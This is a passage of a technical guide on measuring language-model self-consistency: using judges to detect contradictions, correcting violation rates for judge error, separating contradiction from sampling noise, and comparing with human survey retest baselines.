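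Each detector outputs 0 or 1. The combined method weights these outputs by confidence and counts the pair as a contradiction if the total exceeds 0.5, so when the detectors disagree, it follows the more confident one. The method still made some odd mistakes. For example, it missed the contradiction between a rule that all projects started after a certain date must follow a framework and a statement that these projects are exempt from it. It also flagged a pair saying that summaries need approval before submission and that they go out automatically upon submission, though both can be true.

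These figures don't transfer directly to other tests. The labelled pool contained only the pairs that at least one detector had flagged, plus the contradictions that Mantravadi and colleagues had planted. It omits any other contradiction that all three detectors missed, so recall is probably overstated. It also omits easy harmless pairs, which makes the NLI classifier look worse at ignoring harmless pairs than it would be in ordinary use.

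The classifier and GPT-4o are also old. Chan and colleagues tested 13 recent models on 1,599 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The best model, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B, chose the most common human label for 75% of all pairs, 94% of pairs on which at least 80 people agreed, and every pair on which at least 90 agreed. A tester who validates a judge only on clear cases will therefore overestimate its accuracy. The errors are concentrated on pairs where people disagree, and a better judge can't remove those errors.

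### Contradictions that an explanation removes

"Cassie hates coffee" and "she buys coffee every day" seem to conflict until we learn that Cassie's job includes buying coffee for her coworkers. Chan and colleagues used this example to introduce a test of whether models can reconcile apparent contradictions. They took the 275 pairs of statements for which "contradiction" was the most common of 100 human labels. People did not agree unanimously on any of these pairs, and on average only 62% chose "contradiction".

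The Gemma judge called 195 of the 275 pairs contradictory. Other models then wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. An explanation succeeded if the judge found that it didn't contradict the first statement and that the two together made the second statement probably true. The best model, gpt-5.6-sol, succeeded in about 62% of cases. For example, one text mentioned a single clay pot in which a group cooked all its food, and the other mentioned several pots. The model suggested that the pot had worn out and been replaced several times.

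When the researchers supplied explanations that sounded relevant but explained nothing, the judge accepted only 2% of those written by a model and 6% of those written by hand. But it accepted too many of the real explanations. Two people rated 104 of these and agreed on 79. The reported scores imply that the judge accepted 21 of those 79, including nine that both people had rejected. The 62% is therefore probably too high, and it applies to pairs that were already contentious.

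A judge in a consistency test will find almost no contradictions if it can invent any background that would reconcile the two answers. Even if an explanation is possible, the tested model may not have had it in mind. Nachshoni and colleagues found that models made up information to resolve the conflict in about 13% of the cases where they mishandled conflicting sources.

A workable rule lets the judge use the question, the answers and common knowledge, but not invented facts about the case. The tester can also have a strong model write the best explanation of how both answers in each flagged pair could be true, then ask people whether the question or the answers support it. Pairs that only an invented story can reconcile should remain violations, but their number is worth reporting because a stricter or more charitable tester would count them differently.

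### Judges related to the tested model

Language models sometimes favour their own writing. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than the quality of the text warranted, and GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models from their own family. Older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own outputs, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

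Part of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that the cases taken as evidence of this preference are ones where the judge had answered badly, so the question may have been too hard for it to judge. The paper proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own bad answer with how often it prefers an equally bad answer from another model.

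Other studies found no sign of favouritism. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's net error was almost the same for items from a model by its own vendor (−0.041) as for items from three others (−0.039). In the experiment with explanations, gpt-5.6-sol rated Gemma's explanations slightly higher than Gemma did.

Most of this work concerns scores for quality or correctness. When a judge looks for contradictions, both answers come from the tested model, so the judge can't favor one model over another. A more serious problem is that the judge may have the same gaps in knowledge as the tested model. For example, a model may approve Alka-Seltzer for a patient but rule out aspirin because it hasn't learned that Alka-Seltzer contains aspirin. A judge that hasn't learned this either won't detect the contradiction. The judge therefore tends to miss the contradictions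 that the model makes, and the measured violation rate is too low.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the same mechanism in judgments of accuracy. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The paper recommends checking each judge's error rates on each tested model against true labels. A judge from another family is a sensible default, but the check is still needed because models from different companies also share some mistakes.

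### Correcting the violation rate for judge error

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. **Sensitivity** is the share of real contradictions that it flags (the same as recall), and **specificity** is the share of harmless pairs that it leaves alone. Let t be the true violation rate and f the share of pairs that the judge flags. The flags consist of real contradictions that the judge caught and harmless pairs that it flagged by mistake:

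f = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives

t = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges and provides a confidence interval.

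Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 12% of the pairs as contradictory. The corrected estimate of the contradiction rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%. The raw rate is almost 50% higher than this estimate.

Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above that point. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of one third. The true rate in most consistency tests of capable models is well below that, so the raw rate will usually be too high.

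If 1% of answer pairs are contradictory, 1,000 pairs contain 10 contradictions and 990 consistent pairs. The judge flags 9 of the contradictions and about 50 of the consistent pairs, so only about 15% of the flagged pairs are contradictions. A contradiction rate corrected for the judge's errors can still be right, but a list of the flagged pairs would be mostly false positives.

A second judge can filter out false flags. If it has the same error rates as the first and reviews only the flagged pairs, about 77% of the pairs that both judges flag are real contradictions, and the combined sensitivity falls to 0.81. These figures assume that the two judges make independent mistakes, which is another reason not to choose two from the same model family.

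### When the correction fails

The denominator in the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the judge distinguishes contradictions from harmless pairs. If it is zero, the judge flags the same share of both, so the flagged rate contains no information about the true contradiction rate. If it is close to zero, the correction magnifies every error in the inputs.

Even with a good judge, the estimate depends heavily on specificity when contradictions are rare. In the example with 12% flagged, lowering the sensitivity by one point raises the estimate by 0.1 points, but lowering the specificity by one point reduces it by 1.1 points. If the judge flagged five of the 100 harmless pairs used to estimate specificity, the true share of false flags could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the corrected violation rate could be anywhere from 1% to 11%.

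If the flagged rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* for three of the four results on one catalogue, where specificity was estimated from three labels. The tester can report zero but should include the interval, because a negative result usually means there were too few labels.

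The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the labelled sample and the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. The researchers estimated its error rates from 164 labelled pairs and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The full set included pairs of two human comments, but the labelled sample had none. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the error rates carry over.

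Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to errors in the judge's assumed specificity. Suppose two models each contradict themselves in 8% of pairs, but the second writes long, hedged replies that lower the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.92. If the tester corrects both models' measured rates using a specificity of 0.95, the estimates are 8% for the first model and 11.2% for the second.

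*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, in which judges marked two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. For one judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. On these questions, a comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models confidently ranked the less accurate model higher. In Fiedler's simulations with a weak judge, a large enough difference in the judge's error rates between the two models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

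### Drawing the human-labelled sample

The safest sample comes from the test itself, separately for each tested model. The tester draws some flagged and some unflagged pairs at random and has people label them. Suppose the judge flagged 600 of 5,000 pairs. People label 200 of the flagged pairs and find 124 real contradictions (62%). They also label 400 of the unflagged pairs and find 4 (1%). The true rate is then

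0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.01 ≈ 8.3%

with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 9.5%. Labelling 600 pairs at random, without a judge, would give about 6% to 10.5%. This method doesn't need the correction formula or the assumption that error rates carry over from another model.

Such a sample contains a far larger share of flagged pairs than the test does, so testers have to weight the labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Weighting each group by its share of the test changes the sensitivity from 97% (124/128) to 89% and the specificity from 84% to 95%.

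The correction formula is useful when labelling answer pairs from every model is too expensive. The tester can estimate the error rates on some models and apply them to others, but should still label a small sample from each new model to check whether its error rates look similar. Because specificity matters most when violation rates are low, most of the labels should go to harmless pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten pairs of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

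Real contradictions are scarce among the unflagged pairs, so planting some makes sensitivity easier to measure. But planted contradictions tend to be too obvious, and a judge that catches all of them may still miss many real ones. The LegalWiz prompt, for example, specified direct contradictions without words like "may" or "sometimes", whereas models often hedge.

As in the audit of the constraints, two people should label each pair independently, without knowing whether the judge flagged it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed labellers the judge's verdict, which the paper concedes makes people more likely to agree with it and so makes the judge look better than it is. The labellers also need an option for unclear cases and a separate label for abstentions. The tester should report how often the two people disagreed. If they disagree on 10% of the pairs, a corrected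 violation rate of 2% depends mostly on how someone settled those disagreements.

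## Separating contradiction from sampling noise

Even two clearly contradictory answers may differ only by chance. Suppose a model answers yes 70% of the time to each of two equivalent questions. If the tester asks each question once, the answers will differ 42% of the time, even though the wording doesn't affect how often the model says yes. The tester can detect this only by asking each question several times in the same wording.

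### Why identical prompts get different answers

The most obvious source of variation is random token sampling. Testers who run a model on their own computers can make the sampling repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, fixing the seed does not remove differences in the arithmetic. These remain even at temperature zero.

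The arithmetic differs because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds the result back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. On a server, the order of addition depends on how many other requests are in the same batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies changes in batch size as the main reason answers vary at temperature zero.

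The researchers asked an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the two versions differ but don't contradict each other. When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

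This fix slows the model down. In a separate speed test, the same workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for reproducible output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this is why live services rarely use the method.

Caching, like batch size, can change a model's answer to the same prompt. Servers often store their intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) attributes differing answers to this reuse even when every request runs alone. Caching is especially likely to affect consistency tests because repeats and linked questions about one case share most of their text.

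Rounding changes a token's probability most when that probability is near 0.5. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four small open-weight models 50 times on the same prompts and recorded the token probabilities. Those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, and more so in larger batches, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This happens because rounding shifts the score from which the software computes a probability, and a small shift d in that score changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 moves by 0.1 points.

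This noise is small for most first-token readouts. When Li and colleagues repeated their Qwen questions for 20 items, the probabilities differed by 0.005 on average and were identical 76% of the time. The noise can still determine a yes/no answer when the two options are almost equally likely.

A provider may also change the model during the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) warns that providers can alter the hardware, the software or the model itself behind an API endpoint advertised as a fixed version. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists new system prompts and routing errors that send requests to badly configured servers. If the tester asks all the original questions on Monday and all the negated ones on Friday, a change on Wednesday will look like incoherence.

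To prevent this, the tester should send both sides of a pair and their repeats close together, in random order, and log the version the service reports. Asking a few fixed questions at the start and end of the test helps reveal changes the service doesn't report. Token probabilities are more sensitive to these changes than answers are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used them to detect a single step of finetuning, but only 23% of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter returned them.

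### The excess over self-disagreement

Let p be the probability that the model says yes to the first wording, and q the probability that it says yes to the second. If the tester samples each once, the answers disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two samples of the first wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two samples of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the disagreement across wordings leaves

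p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

The disagreement rate across wordings therefore exceeds the average rate within them by exactly the squared difference between the two probabilities. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, an answer to the first wording and an answer to the second disagree 42% of the time. Two answers to the first wording disagree 18% of the time and two answers to the second 48%, which averages 33%. The change of wording adds the remaining 9 percentage points, which equal 0.3².

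The same formula works for negation pairs if q is the probability of answering "no" to the negated question. If there are more than two answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between the two probabilities of each answer.

Because the excess disagreement is the square of the change in probability, small changes are hard to detect. A rewording that changes the probability of yes by 10 points adds only one point to the disagreement rate. Squaring also prevents opposite effects from canceling. A rewording that raises the probability of yes for half the questions and lowers it for the other half can leave the total number of yes answers unchanged, but it still produces an excess.

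Sampling each wording once exaggerates inconsistency because it also counts sampling noise. Comparing majority answers has other problems, as the table shows. The table assumes enough samples to identify each majority answer with certainty.

| Yes, first wording | Yes, second wording | Single samples disagree | Average self-disagreement | Excess | Majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 42% | 33% | 9% | Agree |
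| 0.70 | 0.70 | 42% | 42% | 0% | Agree |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1% | Disagree |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 81% | Disagree |

Single samples give the first two models the same score, although the wording affects only the first model's answers. Comparing majority answers doesn't separate them either, because 90% and 60% are both above 50%. In the third row, comparing majority answers overstates the inconsistency by counting a 10-point difference as a complete contradiction.

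How often majority answers disagree also depends on the number of samples. With the probabilities in the first row, the majorities of five samples disagree about 32% of the time and those of 41 samples about 10% of the time. A violation rate based on majority answers is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states the number of samples.

When the answer is a single word, setting the temperature to zero has much the same effect as taking a majority vote over many samples. In the third row, the model would output yes for one wording and no for the other every time. Repeats of each wording would match, so the tester would find no noise and attribute the whole disagreement to the wording.

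The tester doesn't know p and q and has to estimate them from K samples of each question. Squaring the difference between the observed shares gives too high a result, because the shares differ by chance even when p and q are equal. If both are 0.5 and K is 10, the squared difference averages 0.05, which would suggest a gap of 22 points. An unbiased estimate is

(p̂ − q̂)² − [p̂(1 − p̂) + q̂(1 − q̂)] / (K − 1)

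where p̂ and q̂ are the observed shares. With nine yes answers out of ten for one wording and six for the other, the estimate is 0.09 − 0.037, or about 0.053. Two samples of each question are enough to use the formula. Single estimates are then very rough and sometimes negative, and the tester should average them over all pairs without setting the negative ones to zero, since that would bring the bias back.

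These formulas assume that repeats are independent. A service that stores a whole answer and returns it again violates this assumption and makes the model look perfectly stable. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, avoided commercial services partly because undisclosed caches can interfere with a repetition test.

For free-text answers, the tester should use the same judge to compare repeated answers to one question and answers to different questions. The judge will wrongly flag some pairs as contradictory in both comparisons. If it does so equally often in each, subtracting the rate for repeated answers from the rate for different questions removes these false flags along with the sampling noise.

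### The noise floor for probabilities

When beliefs are measured as probabilities, the violation for a claim and its negation is the distance of s + n from 1, where s and n are the probabilities the model gives to the two statements. If a coherent model's answers vary slightly from call to call, s + n might be 1.03 half the time and 0.97 the other half. The signed errors would average zero, but the absolute errors would average 0.03, so noise gives even a coherent model a positive violation score.

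Li and colleagues estimate this score by asking every question twice. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two answers about the claim, and n₁ and n₂ for the two about its negation. The noise floor is the average over all pairs of

|(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2

The true violation is the same in both rounds, so subtracting one round from the other cancels it and leaves only noise. The difference contains the noise of both rounds, which makes its standard deviation √2 times that of a single round, so the tester divides by √2. By this measure, Jev's violation of 0.064 was about five times its noise floor of 0.013.

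The formula is exact only for independent, normally distributed noise. It can be inaccurate for a model that usually repeats the same answer but occasionally gives a very different one. Suppose s + n is exactly 1 in 90% of rounds and too high or too low by 0.9 in the other 10%. The average violation is 0.09, but the formula gives 0.12. Models that give only a few round probabilities may behave like this.

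Subtracting the noise floor from the measured violation overcorrects. If the true violation is 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a tester will measure an average violation of about 0.058 and a noise floor of 0.040. Subtracting would leave 0.018, about a third of the true value. A violation much larger than the noise needs almost no correction. Averaging Jev's two rounds, which reduces the noise, lowered its violation only from 0.064 to 0.063.

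Squared violations can be corrected exactly, as in the yes/no case. The tester multiplies the signed violation in the first round by the signed violation in the second:

(s₁ + n₁ − 1) × (s₂ + n₂ − 1)

If the noise in the two rounds is independent and averages zero, the expected value of this product is the square of the true violation, whatever the distribution of the noise. Averaging the product over all pairs and then taking the square root gives the typical size of a violation with the noise removed.

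### Repeat noise and question noise

A score also depends on which questions the tester chose. Suppose one model always contradicts itself on half of all possible question pairs and never on the others, while another contradicts itself half the time on every pair. With one sample per question and 100 randomly chosen pairs, both have an expected violation rate of 50% and a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the tester repeats each pair ten times and averages the results, the second model's standard error falls to 1.6 points, but the first model's stays at 5 because all its variation comes from the choice of pairs.

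Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of variation with a standard identity:

total variance = variance of the expected score across questions + average variance between repeats of one question

Wang calls the noise from the choice of questions data noise and the noise from repeats prediction noise, and measured both on accuracy tests for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

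The temperature can change which source of noise is larger. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models understand short programs, repeated runs contributed more noise than the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.8 and less at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore made repeated runs look more precise without making the comparison more reliable.

Wang found that a particular beta distribution of difficulty across questions predicts the total noise in most tests well. For a single model's score, that distribution implies that repeats and the choice of questions each contribute half of the variance. Question noise makes up a smaller share in comparisons between models because the same questions are hard for similar models, so much of the effect of an unusually hard set cancels.

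Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show how much a tester can gain from this. They apply to two typical models with around 50% accuracy.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one sample per question | 6% | 11% |
| Separate scores, averaged over repeats | 4% | 8% |
| Paired by question, one sample | 4% | 8% |
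| Paired by question, averaged over repeats | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Averaging and pairing help about equally when used alone. Together they help much more, because each removes a different part of the noise. To get the same improvement just by adding questions, the tester would need roughly 9 to 36 times as many.

Many published error bars leave out one of the two sources of noise, the choice of questions or the variation between repeated runs. A common method is to run the whole test several times and report how much the total score varies. This ignores the choice of questions and measures the noise from repeats inefficiently. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of an estimate that used the variation within each question.

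All of Wang's data come from accuracy tests, and Wang notes that other tests may behave differently. Violation rates could well behave differently, since each violation depends on at least two answers.

### Evidence from repetition studies

A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. Pinhanez and colleagues gave 26 open-weight models multiple-choice questions ten times each, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and counted a question as answered consistently if the model chose the same option at least nine times. On a general-knowledge test, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 79% of the questions consistently at the lowest temperature and 50% at the highest. Its accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%, and at each temperature it varied by less than half a percentage point between runs.

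The small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) typically answered 50% to 80% of the questions consistently at low temperature. The published version of the study, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (2026), gives 50% to 85%. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters answered 96% to 99% consistently at their best temperatures. Pinhanez and colleagues caution that the larger models may have seen more of the questions in training.

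The nine-out-of-ten rule is a rough measure. If a model gives its favourite answer to each question exactly 90% of the time, about 74% of the questions will pass and the rest will fail by chance. Even among questions that pass, noise can still affect a consistency test. If two equivalent questions each get the same favourite answer 90% of the time, their sampled answers will disagree in 18% of pairs.

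Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, compared the effect of repeating a prompt with the effect of changing it. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using 10 prompts and repeating each 100 times. They then partitioned the variance in each of two scores, the originality and the number of ideas.

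| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeats of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

The rest comes from models responding differently to particular prompts. For the number of ideas, repeated runs of the same prompt caused eight times as much variance as differences between prompts. A study that ran each prompt only once would have attributed some of this noise to the prompts.

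The 36% for originality doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because some of the prompts changed the task considerably, for instance by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Rewording the basic prompt or adding typing errors made little difference to originality. The study also covers only one creative task, in which a good answer can take many forms, so factual yes/no questions may well give very different shares.

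### Dividing a budget between repeats and pairs

With a fixed number of calls, asking each question more times means asking fewer questions. The table shows this trade-off for 1,200 calls and two questions per pair, assuming that every pair is as noisy as the example with 0.9 and 0.6 and that the true excess varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Samples per question | Pairs | 95% margin for the average excess |
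|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | ±4.9 points |
| 4 | 150 | ±4.7 points |
| 8 | 75 | ±5.5 points |

The differences are small, so the tester doesn't need to find the exact optimum. Two to four samples are a sensible default, and taking two lets the tester cover more subjects. The more the true excess varies from pair to pair, the more it helps to add new pairs rather than more samples.

Cost can justify more repeats. A call may cost a fraction of a cent, while a new pair needs someone to write it and two people to check the constraint. If the tester only wants the average violation rate, including noise, the most efficient number of samples is

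K = √[(repeat variance / pair variance) × (cost of a new pair / cost of repeating a pair)]

When the two variances are equal and a new pair costs 100 times as much as a repeat, K is 10. When new pairs are free, K is 1 and the whole budget should go to new pairs, but without repeats the tester can't separate contradiction from sampling noise. A pilot with about 50 pairs and five samples of each question gives a rough estimate of both variances.

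Repeats should cover all pairs or a random sample of them. Repeating only the pairs that produced a violation biases the result. Some of those pairs failed by chance and will pass the second time, which lowers the violation rate. The tester never rechecks the pairs that passed by chance, so nothing offsets the drop.

### Error bars and paired comparisons

The usual formula for a standard error assumes that violations are independent, but in a consistency test they often aren't. If a model wrongly denies that an albatross is a bird, that one answer can break a dozen constraints about albatrosses.

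Suppose a test has 20 constraints for each of 50 animals, and the model violates 5% of the 1,000 constraints. If the constraints were independent, the margin of error would be ±1.4 points. If the correlation between constraints about the same animal is 0.3, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large, and the margin of error is about ±3.5 points.

The tester can account for this with a **bootstrap**, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. Li and colleagues drew 160 cases at random with replacement from their original 160, so some appeared several times and others not at all, and they kept each case's three negation pairs together. They calculated the violation for this new set and repeated the procedure 5,000 times. They took the middle 95% of the results as their interval, which for Jev ran from 0.055 to 0.072.

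The tester should draw units large enough that no two share a question. In the animal example, each unit is one animal. If constraints also connect different animals, the tester has to draw whole groups of connected animals. With only a handful of such groups, no method gives a trustworthy interval, and the tester needs more unrelated subjects.

To compare two models, the tester should ask both the same questions and draw the same cases for both in every round of the bootstrap. The tester should then compute an interval for the difference between their scores, because the separate intervals ignore how the scores vary together and can overlap even when the models differ. For Jev and Qwen's first-token readout, the difference in violation was 0.229, with an interval from 0.206 to 0.253.

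Li and colleagues also ran a permutation test. For each case, they randomly kept or reversed the sign of the difference between the two systems, which simulates results where it doesn't matter which system gave which answers. None of the 10,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the observed one.

Pairing may help much less in consistency tests than in Wang's accuracy tests. It helps when both models do badly on the same questions, but Jev's and Qwen's violations correlated at only 0.18. Judging from the published intervals, pairing narrowed the interval for the difference by only about 4%. Two versions of the same model may well share more violations. Pairing takes no extra testing once both models have answered the same questions, so the tester should still do it but shouldn't count on it when planning the size of the test.

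### Whether randomness is itself a failure

Pinhanez and colleagues argue that the noise itself matters, although subtracting it suggests otherwise. In many countries, they say, a company that gives customers different answers to identical questions may be liable for deception or discrimination, and nobody would trust an AI radiologist that read the same X-ray in contradictory ways. The noise also matters because at least one of two contradictory answers is wrong, whether or not the question changed between them.

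Haase and colleagues treat variability as a defining feature of creative work, where a user who dislikes one set of ideas can ask for another. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether. Thinking Machines Lab regards numerical variation as a fault that engineers can and should fix, but this doesn't settle whether variation from sampling, which developers add on purpose, is also a fault.

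The case against randomness is stronger for factual questions. Suppose 60% of a group of claims are true, and a model answers yes to each claim 60% of the time, whether or not it is true. Its answers will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas always answering yes would be right 60% of the time. The random answers do convey the model's uncertainty, but only to someone who asks repeatedly, while a stated probability of 60% would convey it in one call.

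Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but not the model's uncertainty. When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a trivial rewording may still reverse its answer.

The tester should therefore report the disagreement across questions (42% in the first example), the self-disagreement (33%) and the excess (9%). A hospital whose software reads each X-ray once has to plan for the 42%, but only the 9% is evidence that the phrasing of a question changes a model's answers.

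## Human surveys and retests as a baseline

People contradict themselves too, so testers can judge a model's consistency score by comparing it with a human one. Survey researchers have studied unstable answers for decades, and testers can borrow most of their methods. The human scores are harder to use because people differ from models in ways that affect the result.

### How survey researchers detect unstable answers

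The simplest check is to ask the same people the same question again later. **Test-retest reliability** is how closely the two sets of answers agree, and it depends on the delay. After an hour, people may repeat their first answer only because they remember it, and after two years some of them have changed their minds.

Parallel forms, which are different questions meant to measure the same thing, reduce the effect of memory. But if the answers differ, the reason may be that the questions differ in meaning.

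In a **split-ballot experiment**, researchers randomly give each person one of several versions of a question. *The Logic of the Survey Experiment Reexamined* (2007) lists simplicity as one of the method's major advantages. Because each person answers only one version, memory of an earlier answer can't influence them, but researchers can compare only groups. If 60% say yes to one version and 52% to another, the wording changes the answers of at least 8% of people. The real share could be much larger because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

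Split ballots also show the effects of question order. In a 1948 American experiment, people were more willing to let Communist reporters work in the United States if an interviewer had first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters.

**Acquiescence** is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Questionnaire designers usually counter it by reversing half the statements, so that agreeing with everything produces a score in the middle. A negation test applies the same idea to a single claim.

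### Two explanations of unstable opinions

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected from guessing. Answers given four years apart agreed about as well as answers given two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, agreement should have been lower over the longer interval.

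Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered almost at random. He later called such answers "non-attitudes". In a deliberately extreme version of his model, a share s of people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else tosses a coin at each interview. The agreement between any two interviews is then

s + (1 − s)/2

By this formula, 65% agreement means that only 30% of people have an opinion.

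Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people have conflicting considerations on most political issues, rather than none, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone with seven reasons for a policy and three against might say yes 70% of the time. The theory also explains why small changes in wording or order, which affect what comes to mind, can shift answers in a predictable direction. This wouldn't happen if people answered at random.

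Two interviews aren't enough to settle the dispute, because the same 65% agreement would result if everyone had a preferred side and picked it 77% of the time (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65). With a language model, the tester can ask each question 20 times in separate calls and measure the share of answers on each side. If Converse's extreme model were right, these shares would cluster near 0%, 50% and 100%. Under Zaller and Feldman's theory, many would fall in between, and mentioning an argument in the prompt would change them.

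In *Belief systems today*, Kinder (2006) suggests that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes that people hold with conviction as to those they don't. For a model, these would be the answers that stay the same across every repeat and every wording of a question.

### Measures of agreement

**Percent agreement** is the share of cases with the same answer both times. It is easy to understand, but two unrelated sets of answers can agree often if one answer is very common.

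**Cohen's kappa** allows for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from unrelated answers with the same totals, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If half of the answers are yes in each round, pₑ is 50%, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. If 90% of the answers are yes in each round, pₑ is 82%, and the same agreement gives a kappa of −0.11.

For numerical answers such as probabilities, the **intraclass correlation** is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the cases:

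ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance within cases)

Suppose a model's probabilities for the same claim vary between repeats with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If its average probabilities for different claims vary by 30 points, the ICC is 0.97. If they vary by only 5 points, the ICC is 0.50, although the model is no noisier. An ICC from one set of questions is therefore a poor standard for another set. An ordinary correlation has the same weakness and also ignores constant shifts. If a second form raises every probability by 10 points, the correlation between the forms is still 1.

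Noise in either of two measures lowers the correlation between them. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

This correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If both contain the same bias, such as acquiescence, the corrected figure can be too high.

### A ratio of 0.90

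Suppose people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked an identically worded question again after a delay, and a model gives the same answer 72% of the time when asked two forms of a question with no delay. These figures measure different kinds of consistency, so their ratio, 0.72/0.80 = 0.90, doesn't show that the model is 90% as consistent as people.

A fairer comparison needs two random groups of people. In the second wave, one group gets the same form again and the other gets the alternate form. Suppose they agree with their first answers 80% and 76% of the time, respectively, so changing the form lowers people's agreement by 4 points. Suppose also that a model's answers agree across the two forms 72% of the time. If the model repeats itself 94% of the time when the prompt stays the same, changing the form lowers its agreement by 22 points, far more than for people. If it repeats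 itself only 72% of the time, changing the form has no effect on its agreement. The ratio of the model's agreement across forms to people's agreement on the same form is 0.90 (72/80) in both cases.

The ratio also doesn't correct for agreement by chance. If yes and no are equally common, kappa is 0.60 for the people and 0.44 for the model, and the ratio of the two kappas is 0.73.

A model's ratio can rise even if the model doesn't change. On questions so obscure that people repeat their answers only 72% of the time, a model that also repeats 72% of its answers would score 1.00. If the model's 72% comes from 200 independent questions, sampling error could put the ratio anywhere from 0.82 to 0.98, even if the human figure is exact. Like any consistency score, the ratio doesn't measure accuracy.

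### Simulating a thousand people

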